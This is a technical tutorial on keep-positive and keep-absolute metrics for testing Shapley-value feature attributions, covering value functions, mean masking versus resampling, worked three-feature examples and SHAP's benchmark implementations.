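# Keep-positive and keep-absolute metrics for testing Shapley-value explanations, with masked and resampled features

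## Feature attributions, Shapley values and tests that hide features

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its part in a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of kidney disease from age, blood pressure and a laboratory value. For one patient, the attribution might be +0.12 for blood pressure, +0.05 for age and −0.03 for the laboratory value, meaning that the first two raised the estimated risk and the third lowered it. Many methods produce attributions, and their scores can differ for the same patient and model.

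Keep-positive and keep-absolute metrics test feature attributions. The evaluator leaves the features with the highest scores at their original values, hides the rest, and records the model's output (keep positive) or its accuracy (keep absolute) as the number of kept features grows. Scott Lundberg and colleagues introduced both metrics in a 2019 study of tree-based models that compared their method, TreeExplainer, with others. TreeExplainer computes Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing credit among players.

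### Why faithfulness is hard to check

*Explainable AI needs formalization* distinguishes global methods, which give a feature such as patient age one importance score for the whole model, from local methods, which give it a separate score for each patient. The attributions discussed here are local.

For a linear model, $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$, the coefficients give a local attribution directly, since feature $i$ contributes $\beta_i x_i$. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) explain in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that even this score implicitly compares the feature's value with zero. In their example, a linear model uses height, weight and gender. A man's gender gets a score of 0 if the data code male as 0 and −10 if they code male as 1, although the model's prediction for him is the same. Tree ensembles and deep networks are harder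 to explain because they perform too many operations for a reader to find each feature's role in the parameters.

Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the model itself does with its inputs. Checking it directly would require comparing the attribution with the correct one, which nobody has for a complex model. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues call this a paradox in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, because judging an explanation takes precise knowledge of the model's behaviour, and people want explanations because they lack that knowledge.

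Human judgement is not a reliable test of an attribution, because one that looks sensible to a doctor may describe what a doctor would have used rather than what the model used. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, stress that a heatmap (an attribution for an image, with a score for each pixel) shows what matters to the classifier, which need not match human intuition or even fall on the object in the picture. Artificial data provide a somewhat better test, because whoever generates them knows which features carry the signal. But *XAI-TRIS*, which presents image benchmarks with known informative pixels, notes that a model may rely on only some of those features, and that an explanation that leaves out the others is then just as correct.

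### The value function and the Shapley value

Computing Shapley values requires a number for every subset of the features. Let $D$ be the set of all $d$ features and $S$ any subset of it. The value function $v(S)$ is the model output assigned to an input when only the features in $S$ are known. Thus $v(D)$ is the ordinary prediction $f(x)$, and $v(\varnothing)$ is a default output that is the same for every patient.

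Now let the features become known one at a time, in some order $R$, and write $P_i^R$ for the features that come before feature $i$. When feature $i$ joins them, the value changes by $v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R)$. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all $d!$ possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!} \sum_{R} \left[ v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R) \right]$$

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), the preprint of the TreeExplainer study, writes the formula as an average over all orders of the features. Chen and colleagues write it as a sum over the sets $S$ that do not contain $i$, each weighted by $|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!/d!$. The two forms are equal because exactly $|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!$ orders place the members of $S$, and no other feature, before $i$.

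For example, a small model from the preprint scores how sick a patient is, giving 2 points for a fever, 2 for a cough, and 6 more if the patient has both. Suppose, for now, that an unknown symptom counts as absent. Then for a patient with both symptoms, $v(\varnothing) = 0$, and the value is 2 when only one symptom is known and 10 when both are.

| Order | Change when fever joins | Change when cough joins |
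|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 2 − 0 = 2 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Cough, then fever | 10 − 2 = 8 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5 | 5 |

The symptom added second gets the 6 bonus points, so averaging over the orders splits the bonus equally. The two scores add up to 10, which is $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$. Shapley values add up to this difference for any model, because the changes within each order do.

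The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty features have more than $2 \times 10^{18}$ orders. The sum over sets needs only $2^{20}$ values of $v$, about a million, but that number doubles with each further feature. TreeExplainer avoids this exponential growth for decision trees and ensembles of them, such as random forests, with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time.

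### Marginal and conditional expectations

Counting an unknown symptom as absent was a choice, and a feature such as blood pressure has no comparable "absent" value. The usual solution is to average the model's output over many possible values of the hidden features. Here, $x_S$ denotes the patient's own values on the kept features, and $X_{\bar S}$ denotes random values of the hidden ones.

The marginal expectation is the average output when one draws the hidden features without regard to the kept ones:

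$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[ f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \right], \qquad X_{\bar S} \sim p(X_{\bar S})$$

The conditional expectation is the average output when one draws the hidden features from their distribution given the kept ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[ f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S \right]$$

Suppose that of 100 training patients, 40 have both symptoms, 40 have neither, 10 have only a fever and 10 have only a cough. We keep the fever of the patient above and hide the cough. Half of all patients cough, so the marginal expectation is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Of the 50 patients with a fever, 40 cough, so the conditional expectation is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. The two expectations would be equal if the symptoms were independent.

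Marginal draws pair the kept values with hidden values that seldom accompany them. Here, half of the feverish inputs have no cough, compared with a fifth in the data. Conditional draws avoid this, but their distribution is difficult to estimate. Chen and colleagues also warn that the resulting Shapley values spread credit among correlated features, even where the model does not use all of them. For example, if the model is changed to give 10 points for a fever and ignore the cough, the marginal expectation gives the cough a Shapley value of 0 and the fever 5. Under the conditional expectation, knowing only that the patient has a cough raises the value from 5 to 8, because most coughing patients have a fever. The cough then gets 1.5 and the fever 3.5. Faithfulness here means describing what the model does with its inputs, and by that standard the cough's 1.5 is wrong, though it is defensible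 as an account of what the patient's symptoms reveal about the output.

### Tests that hide features

An evaluator can test an attribution by experimenting on the model, even if nobody knows the correct attribution. Hiding a feature should change the output a lot if the feature played a large part in the prediction, and not at all if it played no part. The evaluator can therefore hide features in order of their scores and observe how the output changes.

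Samek and colleagues turned this into a general procedure for images, extending earlier work in which Bach and colleagues had flipped single binary pixels. Starting from the original image $x^{(0)}$, they took the regions in order of relevance, highest first, and replaced each 9 × 9 patch of pixels with random values. They called the summary score the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For one image and $L$ steps it is

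$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left[ f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right]$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements; the reported figure is the mean over all images. A good heatmap makes the output fall early and so gives a large area. The experiment used 5,040 images from each of three datasets, replaced the first 100 regions (15.7% of each image), and repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the network's output back through its layers to the pixels, had the largest area on all three datasets. Heatmaps made from partial derivatives did worse than a random order on one of them.

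Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed two metrics, deletion and insertion, in *RISE* (2018). For deletion, the evaluator removes the most important pixels first and plots the probability of the class against the fraction removed. A small area under this curve is good. For a fixed image and the same replacements, AOPC equals the original output minus the average height of the curve, so a smaller area means a larger AOPC. For insertion, the evaluator starts with an empty image and adds the most important pixels first, and a large area is good. Neither metric requires the output to be a class probability. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) applies both to models that locate objects, replacing the probability with the similarity between the original detection and the output for the partly hidden image.

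Insertion and deletion test slightly different things, even with the same heatmap and model. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for deletion because its first steps stay close to the real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary baseline far from the input, in that case a black image. A sharp heatmap that picks out a few decisive regions does well on deletion, while one that spreads its scores more widely tends to do well on insertion, where secondary information helps raise the model's output. In the paper's comparison, RISE's own attribution method did best on insertion and a different method did best on deletion.

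In all these tests, a partly hidden input may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output may change for that reason alone. Some researchers therefore retrain the model on the altered inputs, but retraining takes much more computation and has its own problems.

The procedure is closely related to the Shapley formula. Each point on an insertion curve is the model's output with some features known and the others hidden, which is $v(S)$ for one particular way of hiding features. The Shapley value averages over every order in which features can become known, whereas the test uses only the order given by the attribution.

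### The 21 metrics of the TreeExplainer study

Where the image studies had used one or two curves, *Explainable AI for Trees* crossed three choices. The evaluator either keeps the top-ranked features and hides the rest, or removes the top-ranked features and leaves the rest. The ranking is positive (largest scores first), negative (most negative scores first) or absolute (largest scores in absolute size first). The third choice is what to put in place of a hidden feature:

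- mask: the feature's mean in the training data;
- resample: values from random training rows, with the model's outputs averaged over the rows;
- impute: values predicted from the kept features.

Two actions (keep and remove), three rankings (positive, negative and absolute) and three ways of hiding features make 18 metrics. Keep positive, the counterpart of insertion, restores the features with the largest positive scores, and the output should rise quickly. Keep negative restores the features with the most negative scores, and the output should fall. Remove positive, the counterpart of deletion, hides the features with the largest positive scores, and the output should fall. Remove negative hides the features with the most negative scores, and the output should rise. The absolute versions record accuracy, because the model may need a feature with a large score of either sign to be right.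 Accuracy should rise early under keep absolute and fall early under remove absolute.

The last three of the 21 metrics are runtime, local accuracy and consistency, none of which involves hiding features in order. Runtime is how long a method takes to produce its explanations. Local accuracy is how closely the scores and the default output add up to the model's prediction. Consistency is the guarantee that a feature's score won't go down if the model changes so that the feature has a larger effect.

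The number of metrics changed before publication. *From local explanations to global understanding with explainable AI for trees*, the journal version (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, January 2020), gives 15 in the caption to its main comparison of methods, which covers three classification models on a dataset of chronic kidney disease. A grid with two ways of hiding features instead of three would give 15 metrics (2 × 3 × 2 = 12, plus the other three), so the figure most likely leaves out one of the three ways.

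SHAP, the Python package through which Lundberg distributes TreeExplainer, still includes parts of the grid. Its *Benchmark XGBoost explanations* runs keep and remove tests with positive and negative rankings on the model's output, though according to a comment in its code, the primary metric is a different measure, explanation error.

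## How keep positive turns attributions into a curve and an area

Keep positive tests whether an attribution identifies the features that raised the model's output the most. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, the procedure for one input, such as one patient's record, has five steps:

1. Compute the attribution and sort the features by score, largest first.
2. Choose a fraction of the features to keep. Leave that many features, from the top of the list, at their original values, but never keep a feature with a negative score.
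3. Hide all the other features by mean masking, resampling or imputation.
4. Run the model on the altered input and record its output.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for eleven fractions, and plot the output against the fraction.

Lundberg and colleagues averaged this curve over 100 test inputs and 10 models, each trained on a different split of the data. The area under the average curve is the explanation method's score, and a larger area is better. With mean masking, the test takes 11 × 100 × 10 = 11,000 model outputs. Resampling takes 100 times as many, because the output for each altered input is averaged over 100 random training rows.

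The curve can also be written with the value function. Suppose an input has $d$ features, of which $n_+$ have positive scores. At fraction $q$, the evaluator keeps the set $K_q$, which contains the top $\min(qd,\, n_+)$ features, with $qd$ rounded to a whole number. The height of the curve, $y(q)$, is the average of $v(K_q)$ over the test inputs. The trapezoid rule joins the eleven points with straight lines and adds up the area beneath them:

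$$A = \sum_{j=1}^{10} (q_j - q_{j-1})\, \frac{y_{j-1} + y_j}{2}$$

If the fractions run from 0 to 1, the area equals the average height of the curve, so it has the same units as the model's output. The area under the averaged curve equals the average of the areas for each input. Inputs whose outputs can change a lot therefore count for more than inputs whose outputs hardly change.

The area depends on the model and the data as well as on the attribution, so it is mainly useful for comparing methods on the same model and inputs. The main figure in *Explainable AI for Trees* rescales the results on each metric so that, for each model, they run from the worst method to the best. Its colours therefore show the ranking of the methods but not the size of the gaps, and the worst method may be only slightly behind the best.

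### An example with three features

Suppose that a model has three independent features, each equal to 0 or 1 with equal chance, and that its output is

$$f(x) = 4\,[x_1 > t] + 3x_2 - 2x_3$$

Here $[x_1 > t]$ is 1 if $x_1$ is above the threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $t$ lies between 0 and 1. We explain the input (1, 1, 1), whose output is 4 + 3 − 2 = 5, and hide features by resampling.

$x_1$ is 1 in half of the training rows, so it contributes 2 on average when hidden. In the same way, $x_2$ contributes 1.5 and $x_3$ contributes −1 when hidden. The output with everything hidden is therefore 2.5. Restoring $x_1$ raises its contribution from 2 to 4, whichever other features are known, so its Shapley value is 2. The Shapley values of $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 1.5 and −1. The three values add up to 2.5, the difference between the actual output and the output with everything hidden.

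Now we keep features in the order of these scores. The output is 2.5 with nothing kept, 4.5 with $x_1$ kept, and 6 with $x_1$ and $x_2$ kept. A fraction of 1 would leave room for $x_3$ as well, but its score is negative, so it stays hidden and the output stays at 6. Three features allow only four different numbers of kept features, so this curve has four points instead of eleven. Its area is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{2.5 + 4.5}{2} + \frac{4.5 + 6}{2} + \frac{6 + 6}{2}\right) = 4.92$$

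The table compares the Shapley values with three faulty attributions. The last column gives the area for insertion, which restores every feature in order of score and uses the same resampling.

| Scores for $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | Keep-positive curve | Keep-positive area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1.5, −1 (Shapley values) | 2.5, 4.5, 6, 6 | 4.92 | 4.75 |
| 1.5, 2, −1 ($x_2$ ahead of $x_1$) | 2.5, 4, 6, 6 | 4.75 | 4.58 |
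| 2, 1.5, 1 (wrong sign for $x_3$) | 2.5, 4.5, 6, 5 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| 2, −1.5, −1 (wrong sign for $x_2$) | 2.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 4.17 | 3.92 |

Putting $x_2$ ahead of $x_1$ lowers the area by 1/6, the same amount as wrongly keeping $x_3$ at the end. The swap lowers one point in the middle of the curve by 0.5. Keeping $x_3$ lowers the last point by 1, but that point has half the weight of a middle point because it belongs to only one trapezoid instead of two.

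Giving $x_2$ the wrong sign reduces the area by much more, 0.75, because $x_2$ then stays hidden for the rest of the curve. A harmful feature with a small positive score reduces it less, since it enters late.

A useful method should produce a larger area than random scores do. If every score is equally likely to be positive or negative, the average curve in this example is 2.5, 3.23, 3.65, 3.75, and the average area is 3.33. The benchmark notebook in SHAP includes a method with random scores for comparison. This method does so much worse than the others that the notebook plots the others again on their own, to make the smaller differences between them visible.

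No attribution can score above 4.92 here, because the three effects add up and sorting by Shapley value restores the features with the largest gains first. Many other attributions can equal that score, because keep positive does not test the size of the attributed values. For example, values of 200, 0.1 and −5,000 have the same order and signs as the Shapley values, so they give the same curve.

### The cap on kept features

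Keep positive never keeps features with negative scores, so the curve goes flat once the evaluator has kept every feature with a positive score. The curve can therefore end at a different value from the model's output for the full input. In the example, it ends at 6 rather than 5 because $x_3$, which lowers the output by 1, is still hidden.

An insertion curve, by contrast, always ends at the original output because insertion restores every feature, so insertion tests only the order of the features. In the table, the Shapley values and the scores with the wrong sign for $x_3$ put the features in the same order, so insertion gives both 4.75. Keep positive gives the Shapley values 4.92 and the scores with the wrong sign 4.75.

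Adding the same number to every score leaves the insertion curve unchanged, but it can move some features from negative to positive and so change the keep-positive curve. Keep positive therefore tests whether a score of zero correctly separates the features that raised the output from those that lowered it.

Because of the cap, keep positive ignores the order of the features with negative scores, which insertion does test. Keep negative covers this part of the attribution by starting from the most negative scores. For the Shapley values in the example, the keep-negative curve is 2.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5.

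With many features, the flat part can be long. The chronic kidney disease data in the TreeExplainer study have 333 features. If half of them have positive scores for one patient, the right half of that patient's curve is flat, and its height depends only on which features have positive scores, not on their order. The average curve may still change there, because patients with a larger number of positive scores reach their caps later. A fraction of 0.8 on the horizontal axis therefore means that the evaluator keeps at most 80% of the features, and fewer for many patients.

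Some methods never produce negative scores, so the cap does not limit them. SHAP's *experiments.py*, a script that sets up the older benchmark runs, lists two such methods for tree models. One is gain, which credits each feature with the reduction in training error from the splits that use it. The other averages the absolute Shapley values for each feature. Both measure how much a feature matters to the model as a whole, so they cannot show that a feature lowered one patient's output. Under keep positive, features that lower the output are eventually restored along with those that raise it. A low area for gain is a fair result if the goal is to find the features that raised this patient's risk, but it is weak evidence that gain ranks features badly by overall importance.

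### Spacing, zero scores and ties

Lundberg and colleagues do not specify in their description of the metric how the eleven fractions are spaced. The spacing matters when there are many features. With even steps of 10%, the first point after zero would keep 33 of the 333 features in the kidney data. Reordering the top 33 would then leave the area unchanged, though a doctor reading an explanation may look at only the first five or ten scores. Closer spacing at the start would make the metric more sensitive to the features that people look at. The trapezoid rule works with either spacing, because it multiplies each average height by the width of its step.

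The description also leaves open whether a feature with a score of exactly zero may be kept. Often this makes no difference, because keeping a feature the model ignores changes nothing under mean masking or resampling.

Whether the evaluator keeps features with zero scores matters when a method measures its scores from a different starting point. In the example, the output for the input (1, 1, 0) is 7. A hidden $x_3$ lowers the output by 1 point on average, and here $x_3$ does not lower it, so its Shapley value is +1. A method that multiplies each coefficient by the feature's value would give $x_3$ a score of −2 × 0 = 0. For this same attribution, the curve ends at 7 and the area is 5.08 if the evaluator keeps features with zero scores. If it does not, the curve ends at 6 and the area is 4.92.

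To break ties, the older code in SHAP adds tiny random numbers to the scores before sorting. It uses a fixed seed, so tied features fall in the same order every time the benchmark runs. The order is still arbitrary, but it doesn't add noise to a comparison between two methods. For the patient with a fever and a cough in the earlier example, whose two scores are both 5, either order gives the same curve. But if two features with equal scores have different effects when kept alone, the area depends partly on the seed.

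### The older functions in SHAP

The SHAP package contains two implementations of keep positive. The older one has a separate function for each way of hiding features. The mean-masking function, `keep_mask`, copies the test data and, in each row, sorts the features by score, keeps the top ones, and replaces the others with their training means. It then runs the model on the whole altered table and passes the outputs to another function, which summarises them. The same code can therefore compute both keep positive, which uses the mean output, and keep absolute, which uses a measure of accuracy.

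The maximum number of features to keep is a list with one entry per row, so it can differ between patients. The resampling function, `keep_resample`, works the same way, except that it makes 100 copies of each row, fills in the hidden features from 100 training rows, and averages the 100 outputs. It draws the training rows once and uses them for every test input, so all patients have the same background. A third function imputes the hidden features, and others retrain the model.

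The script that sets up these runs may also explain why the main comparison in the journal version of the TreeExplainer study has 15 metrics instead of 21. In SHAP's lists of metrics for regression and classification, all the imputation versions are commented out. Exactly 15 metrics remain, so the journal figure very probably leaves out the imputation metrics.

### SequentialMasker and the current package

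The newer implementation is a single class, `SequentialMasker`, which can replace many of the older functions. The user chooses whether to keep or remove features, and whether to rank them by positive, negative or absolute score. The user also supplies a "masker", an object that determines how to hide features. The blogger e0hyl explains in *SHAP benchmark* that the masker named `Independent` averages over a background dataset, which amounts to resampling. If the background were a single row of training means, the same masker would perform mean masking.

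The two implementations also differ in how much of the experiment they run. The older metric functions take a dataset, a procedure for training a model and the name of an explanation method, then run the rest of the experiment. `SequentialMasker` takes a trained model and attributions that the user has already computed. This makes it easier to test a model that is already in use, but a user who wants to average over 10 models, as Lundberg and colleagues did, has to train them and repeat the test for each one.

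SHAP also has shorter demonstrations. *Tabular Data Explanation Benchmarking* trains a model of 100 trees on California house prices, explains it with TreeExplainer, and runs keep positive and keep negative with a related class, `SequentialPerturbation`. The result contains the points of the curve as well as the area, so the user can see where one method overtakes another. *Text Data Explanation Benchmarking* applies the same test to machine translation, and *Image Data Explanation Benchmarking* applies it to image classification.

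Explanation error, the primary measure in the newer benchmark notebook, tests the size of the scores, which keep positive does not test. According to SHAP's *_explanation_error.py*, it restores features in random orders, ten per input by default. At each step, it compares the model's output with the output predicted from the attribution, which is the output with every feature hidden plus the scores of the restored features. The error is the square root of the average squared difference.

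In the three-feature example, the Shapley values have an error of zero. When $x_1$ is restored, the prediction from the scores is 2.5 + 2 = 4.5, which matches the model's output. If we multiplied all the scores by ten, keep positive would still give 4.92, but the prediction at this step would be 22.5. The code needs checking before use, because in one fork of the package the file computes the final figure from the last input alone, although its comments describe an average over all inputs.

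The older implementation was still in the package in 2026. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) for version 0.52.0, released on 28 May, include a fix for incorrect calls in the older metrics module. The fix may have changed some results, so anyone who publishes keep-positive areas from that module should report the version number.

The three-feature example is a quick check on any version. With the Shapley values as scores, the curve ends at 6 if the code applies the cap and at 5 if it does not. With the score of $x_3$ changed from −1 to 0, the curve ends at 5 if the code keeps features with a score of zero and at 6 if it hides them.

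## Hiding features by their mean, and the assumption of linearity

Mean masking is the simplest way to hide features, because the evaluator runs the model only once for each altered input, with every hidden feature at its training mean. If $\mu_{\bar S}$ denotes the means of the hidden features, the masked output is

$$v_{\text{mask}}(S) = f(x_S, \mu_{\bar S})$$

Replacing hidden features with their means gives the model's output for a single artificial input, whereas the marginal and conditional expectations average many outputs. *Explainable AI for Trees* says that masking approximates the conditional expectation "only if the model is linear". This warning is useful but not quite accurate, because masking can be wrong for a linear model if the features are correlated, and it is right for some non-linear models.

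In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Lee (2017) simplify the conditional expectation using two assumptions, either of which can fail while the other holds. They first assume that the features are independent, which turns the conditional expectation into the marginal expectation. They then assume that the model is linear, which turns the marginal expectation into the model's output at the mean.

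### When masking equals the marginal expectation

Suppose that, with the kept features fixed at $x_S$, the output is a linear function of the hidden features $z$:

$$f(x_S, z) = a(x_S) + \sum_{i \in \bar S} b_i(x_S)\, z_i$$

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the marginal expectation is $a(x_S) + \sum b_i(x_S)\, \mu_i$, which is exactly the masked output. This holds even if the hidden features are correlated with each other, and however the kept features affect $a$ and $b_i$. But a keep-positive curve starts with every feature hidden, so masking is guaranteed to give the marginal expectation along the whole curve only if the model is linear in all its features together.

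A product of two hidden features causes no error if the features are independent. The average of a product is $\mathbb{E}[X_i X_j] = \mu_i \mu_j + \text{Cov}(X_i, X_j)$, and masking leaves out the covariance. For example, the sickness score from earlier gives 2 points for a fever, 2 for a cough and 6 more for both. Half of the 100 training patients have a fever and half have a cough, so masking both symptoms gives 1 + 1 + 6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 3.5. The patients' average score is higher, at 4.4, because the two symptoms usually occur together. The difference of 0.9 is 6 times the covariance of 0.15. If we keep the fever and hide only the cough, the score is linear in the hidden feature, so masking gives the marginal expectation of 6.

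Products of three or more hidden features are harmless if those features are all independent of each other. Chen and colleagues call independence between all features a strong assumption, and independence between the kept and hidden features a milder one. Resampling whole training rows matches the conditional expectation under the milder assumption alone.

Even if the features are independent, replacing a feature with its mean gives the wrong average for a squared term, because $\mathbb{E}[X_i^2] = \mu_i^2 + \text{Var}(X_i)$ and the variance is positive unless the feature is constant. Suppose a model adds $((b - 120)/20)^2$ points of risk for a blood pressure $b$, so that low and high readings both raise the risk. If patients have a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 20, masking blood pressure with its mean adds 0 points, the minimum, while the average over patients is 1 point.

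A threshold such as $[x_i > t]$ causes a larger problem. Its average is the share of patients with $x_i$ above $t$, but masking can only give 0 or 1.

| Term with hidden features | Masked value | Marginal expectation |
|---|---|---|
| $X_i$ | $\mu_i$ | $\mu_i$ |
| $X_i X_j$ | $\mu_i \mu_j$ | $\mu_i \mu_j + \text{Cov}(X_i, X_j)$ |
| $X_i^2$ | $\mu_i^2$ | $\mu_i^2 + \text{Var}(X_i)$ |
| $[X_i > t]$ | 1 if $\mu_i > t$, otherwise 0 | $P(X_i > t)$ |

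TreeExplainer explains decision trees, which consist entirely of thresholds. When a tree splits on a hidden feature, mean masking sends the input down one branch, whereas TreeExplainer's default algorithm follows both and weights each by the number of training samples that reached it. With every feature hidden, masking therefore returns the value of a single leaf, while TreeExplainer averages over all the leaves.

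### When masking equals the conditional expectation

For a linear model, the conditional expectation is $a(x_S) + \sum b_i(x_S)\, \mathbb{E}[X_i \mid X_S = x_S]$. It equals the masked output if knowing the kept features does not change the means of the hidden ones.

The sickness score without its 6 bonus points is linear, but masking still gives the wrong value. If we keep a patient's fever and hide the cough, masking gives 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 3. But 80% of patients with a fever also cough, so the conditional expectation is 2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6.

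The condition on the means is weaker than full independence. If older patients had the same average blood pressure as younger ones but a wider spread, age and blood pressure would be dependent, yet masking blood pressure would still be exact for a linear model. It would generally not be exact for a model with a blood-pressure threshold, because the share of patients above the threshold would change with age.

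If the model is linear and the features are independent, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is $w_i (x_i - \mu_i)$, where $w_i$ is its coefficient and $\mu_i$ is its mean. Restoring the feature raises the masked output by the same amount, so each step up the keep-positive curve equals a Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee give this formula with a default output of $b$, the model's intercept, but the scores add up to the prediction only if the default is $b + \sum w_j \mu_j$, the output at the mean.

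### How a threshold reverses the result

In the earlier three-feature model, $4\,[x_1 > t] + 3x_2 - 2x_3$ with 0/1 features, the exact value of $t$ between 0 and 1 doesn't affect the output for any real input. With either $t = 0.4$ or $t = 0.6$, the model adds 4 points when $x_1 = 1$ and none when $x_1 = 0$.

The value of $t$ does matter under masking, because a hidden $x_1$ takes its mean, 0.5. This is above the threshold when $t = 0.4$, so it adds the full 4 points, but it adds nothing when $t = 0.6$. The table shows the keep-positive results for the input (1, 1, 1) with the Shapley values, which rank $x_1$ first, and then with the faulty attribution that ranks $x_2$ first.

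| Way of hiding | Curve, $x_1$ first | Area | Curve, $x_2$ first | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, $t = 0.4$ | 4.5, 4.5, 6, 6 | 5.25 | 4.5, 6, 6, 6 | 5.75 |
| Masking, $t = 0.6$ | 0.5, 4.5, 6, 6 | 4.58 | 0.5, 2, 6, 6 | 3.75 |
| Resampling, either $t$ | 2.5, 4.5, 6, 6 | 4.92 | 2.5, 4, 6, 6 | 4.75 |

With $t = 0.4$, the faulty attribution's area is 0.5 larger than that of the Shapley values. With $t = 0.6$, the Shapley values' area is 0.83 larger. Resampling gives each attribution the same area in both models, and the Shapley values' area is 0.17 larger. In the first model, even an attribution that gives $x_1$ a score of 0 gets the maximum area of 5.75, although changing $x_1$ from 0 to 1 always raises the output by 4.

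Averaging over many inputs would not remove the reversal. The order of $x_1$ and $x_2$ matters only for inputs where both features raised the output, and masking causes the same error on all of those inputs.

The problem may be smaller for a large ensemble of trees if its thresholds are spread out. Suppose ten trees each add 0.4 points when $x_1$ passes a threshold, and the thresholds are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. A hidden $x_1$ then passes five of them and adds 2 points, the same as under resampling. This is more likely with a continuous feature such as age, where different trees split at different values. For a 0/1 feature, the trees are likely to share a threshold, since software that splits halfway between neighbouring values always splits at 0.5. A feature that equals 1 in 51% of the training rows then counts as 1 when hidden, and one that equals 1 in 49% counts as 0. The TreeExplainer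 study trained its ten models on different splits of the data, so a hidden feature with a mean close to 0.5 could count as 1 in one model and 0 in another.

The masked areas still correctly test explanations of how the output for one input differs from the output for a fixed reference input. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) describes baseline Shapley values, which are explanations of this kind. If the reference is the mean of the data, the value function is the masked output, and no assumption about linearity or independence is needed. In the example, the baseline Shapley values are 0, 1.5 and −1 for $t = 0.4$, and 4, 1.5 and −1 for $t = 0.6$. Both sets of scores get the largest possible area under masking.

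Masking therefore favours attribution methods that use the mean as their reference. DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks that compares each input with a reference chosen by the user, is one of these if the user chooses the mean. A larger masked area for such a method may only show that the method and the metric hide features in the same way.

### Means that are not possible values

Masking replaces a 0/1 feature, such as whether a patient has a fever, with its mean, a fraction that no real input contains. Mase and colleagues note that some components of a mean input may be impossible. Whether this matters depends on how the model behaves between the possible values. One of their examples is the function $x_1 x_2 (1 - x_3)$, which equals 1 for the input (1, 1, 0) and 0 for the other seven combinations of three 0/1 features. If all eight combinations are equally common, every mean is 0.5,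 and masking all three features gives 0.125, which equals the average output. But if (1, 1, 0) cannot occur and the other seven are equally common, the function is 0 for every real input, while masking gives $(3/7)^3 = 0.079$.

The function gives the right average in the first case because it fills in the values between 0 and 1 smoothly, without a threshold. Any model with 0/1 features can be extended in this way. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, describe an extension $g$ that takes a weighted average of the model's outputs over all combinations of $m$ such features:

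$$g(x) = \sum_{u \subseteq \{1, \dots, m\}} f(\mathbf{1}_u, \mathbf{0}_{\bar u}) \prod_{j \in u} x_j \prod_{j \notin u} (1 - x_j)$$

Here, $f(\mathbf{1}_u, \mathbf{0}_{\bar u})$ is the output when the features in $u$ are 1 and the others are 0. At the mean, each weight is the probability of that combination of feature values if the features are independent, so $g$ returns the marginal expectation. For the three-feature model, $g$ replaces the threshold with $4x_1$, and the reversal disappears.

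Each additional 0/1 feature doubles the number of model outputs needed to compute $g$. In the Bangalore house-price dataset that Hama and colleagues used, 36 of the 38 features were 0/1, so computing $g$ would take about 69 billion model outputs. They also used integrated gradients, an attribution method that follows the model's slope along a straight line between two inputs. This required values between 0 and 1, and they chose to pass the fractions directly to their neural network. In their insertion and deletion tests, they avoided fractions by using another real house as the reference.

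Categories add a further problem, because data often store them as several 0/1 columns, of which exactly one is 1 in each row (one-hot coding). If 40% of patients live in the north, 35% in the south and 25% in the west, masking all three columns sets them to 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and a tree with thresholds at 0.5 treats the patient as living in none of the regions. If we keep the north column of a northern patient and mask the others, the row describes someone who lives in the north and also partly in the south and west. Even a linear model then gives the wrong conditional expectation, because a 1 in the north column means that the other two must be 0. Keeping or masking the three columns together avoids this error, but a tree can still treat a patient whose region is masked as living in none of them.

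Coding the regions as 1, 2 and 3 is no better. The mean code is 1.85, so a tree with thresholds at 1.5 and 2.5 treats all patients whose region is hidden as if they were from the South.

The mean of a continuous feature can also be atypical. If a laboratory value is 1 for 95% of patients and 41 for the rest, its mean is 3, and a threshold at 2 puts every patient with a hidden value in the abnormal group. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) lists the median as another fixed replacement for a hidden feature. Here the median is 1, a normal result. For a 0/1 feature, the median is usually the more common value, so it avoids fractions but still doesn't represent patients with the other value.

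### Cost and sampling noise

Masking needs a hundredth as many model outputs as resampling. If a model takes a millisecond per output, running the TreeExplainer study's keep-positive test on one explanation method would take 11 seconds with masking and about 18 minutes with resampling.

Masking also has no sampling noise because the mean uses every training row, whereas the result of resampling depends on which rows the evaluator draws. In the three-feature example, the true difference between the two attributions under resampling is 0.17. An estimate from 100 random rows has a standard error of about 0.08, so the faulty attribution would get the better score about 2% of the time. Averaging over test inputs does not reduce this error if they all use the same 100 rows, as in SHAP's older code. Still, a 2% chance of the wrong result is far better than masking with $t = 0.4$, which gives the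 wrong result every time.

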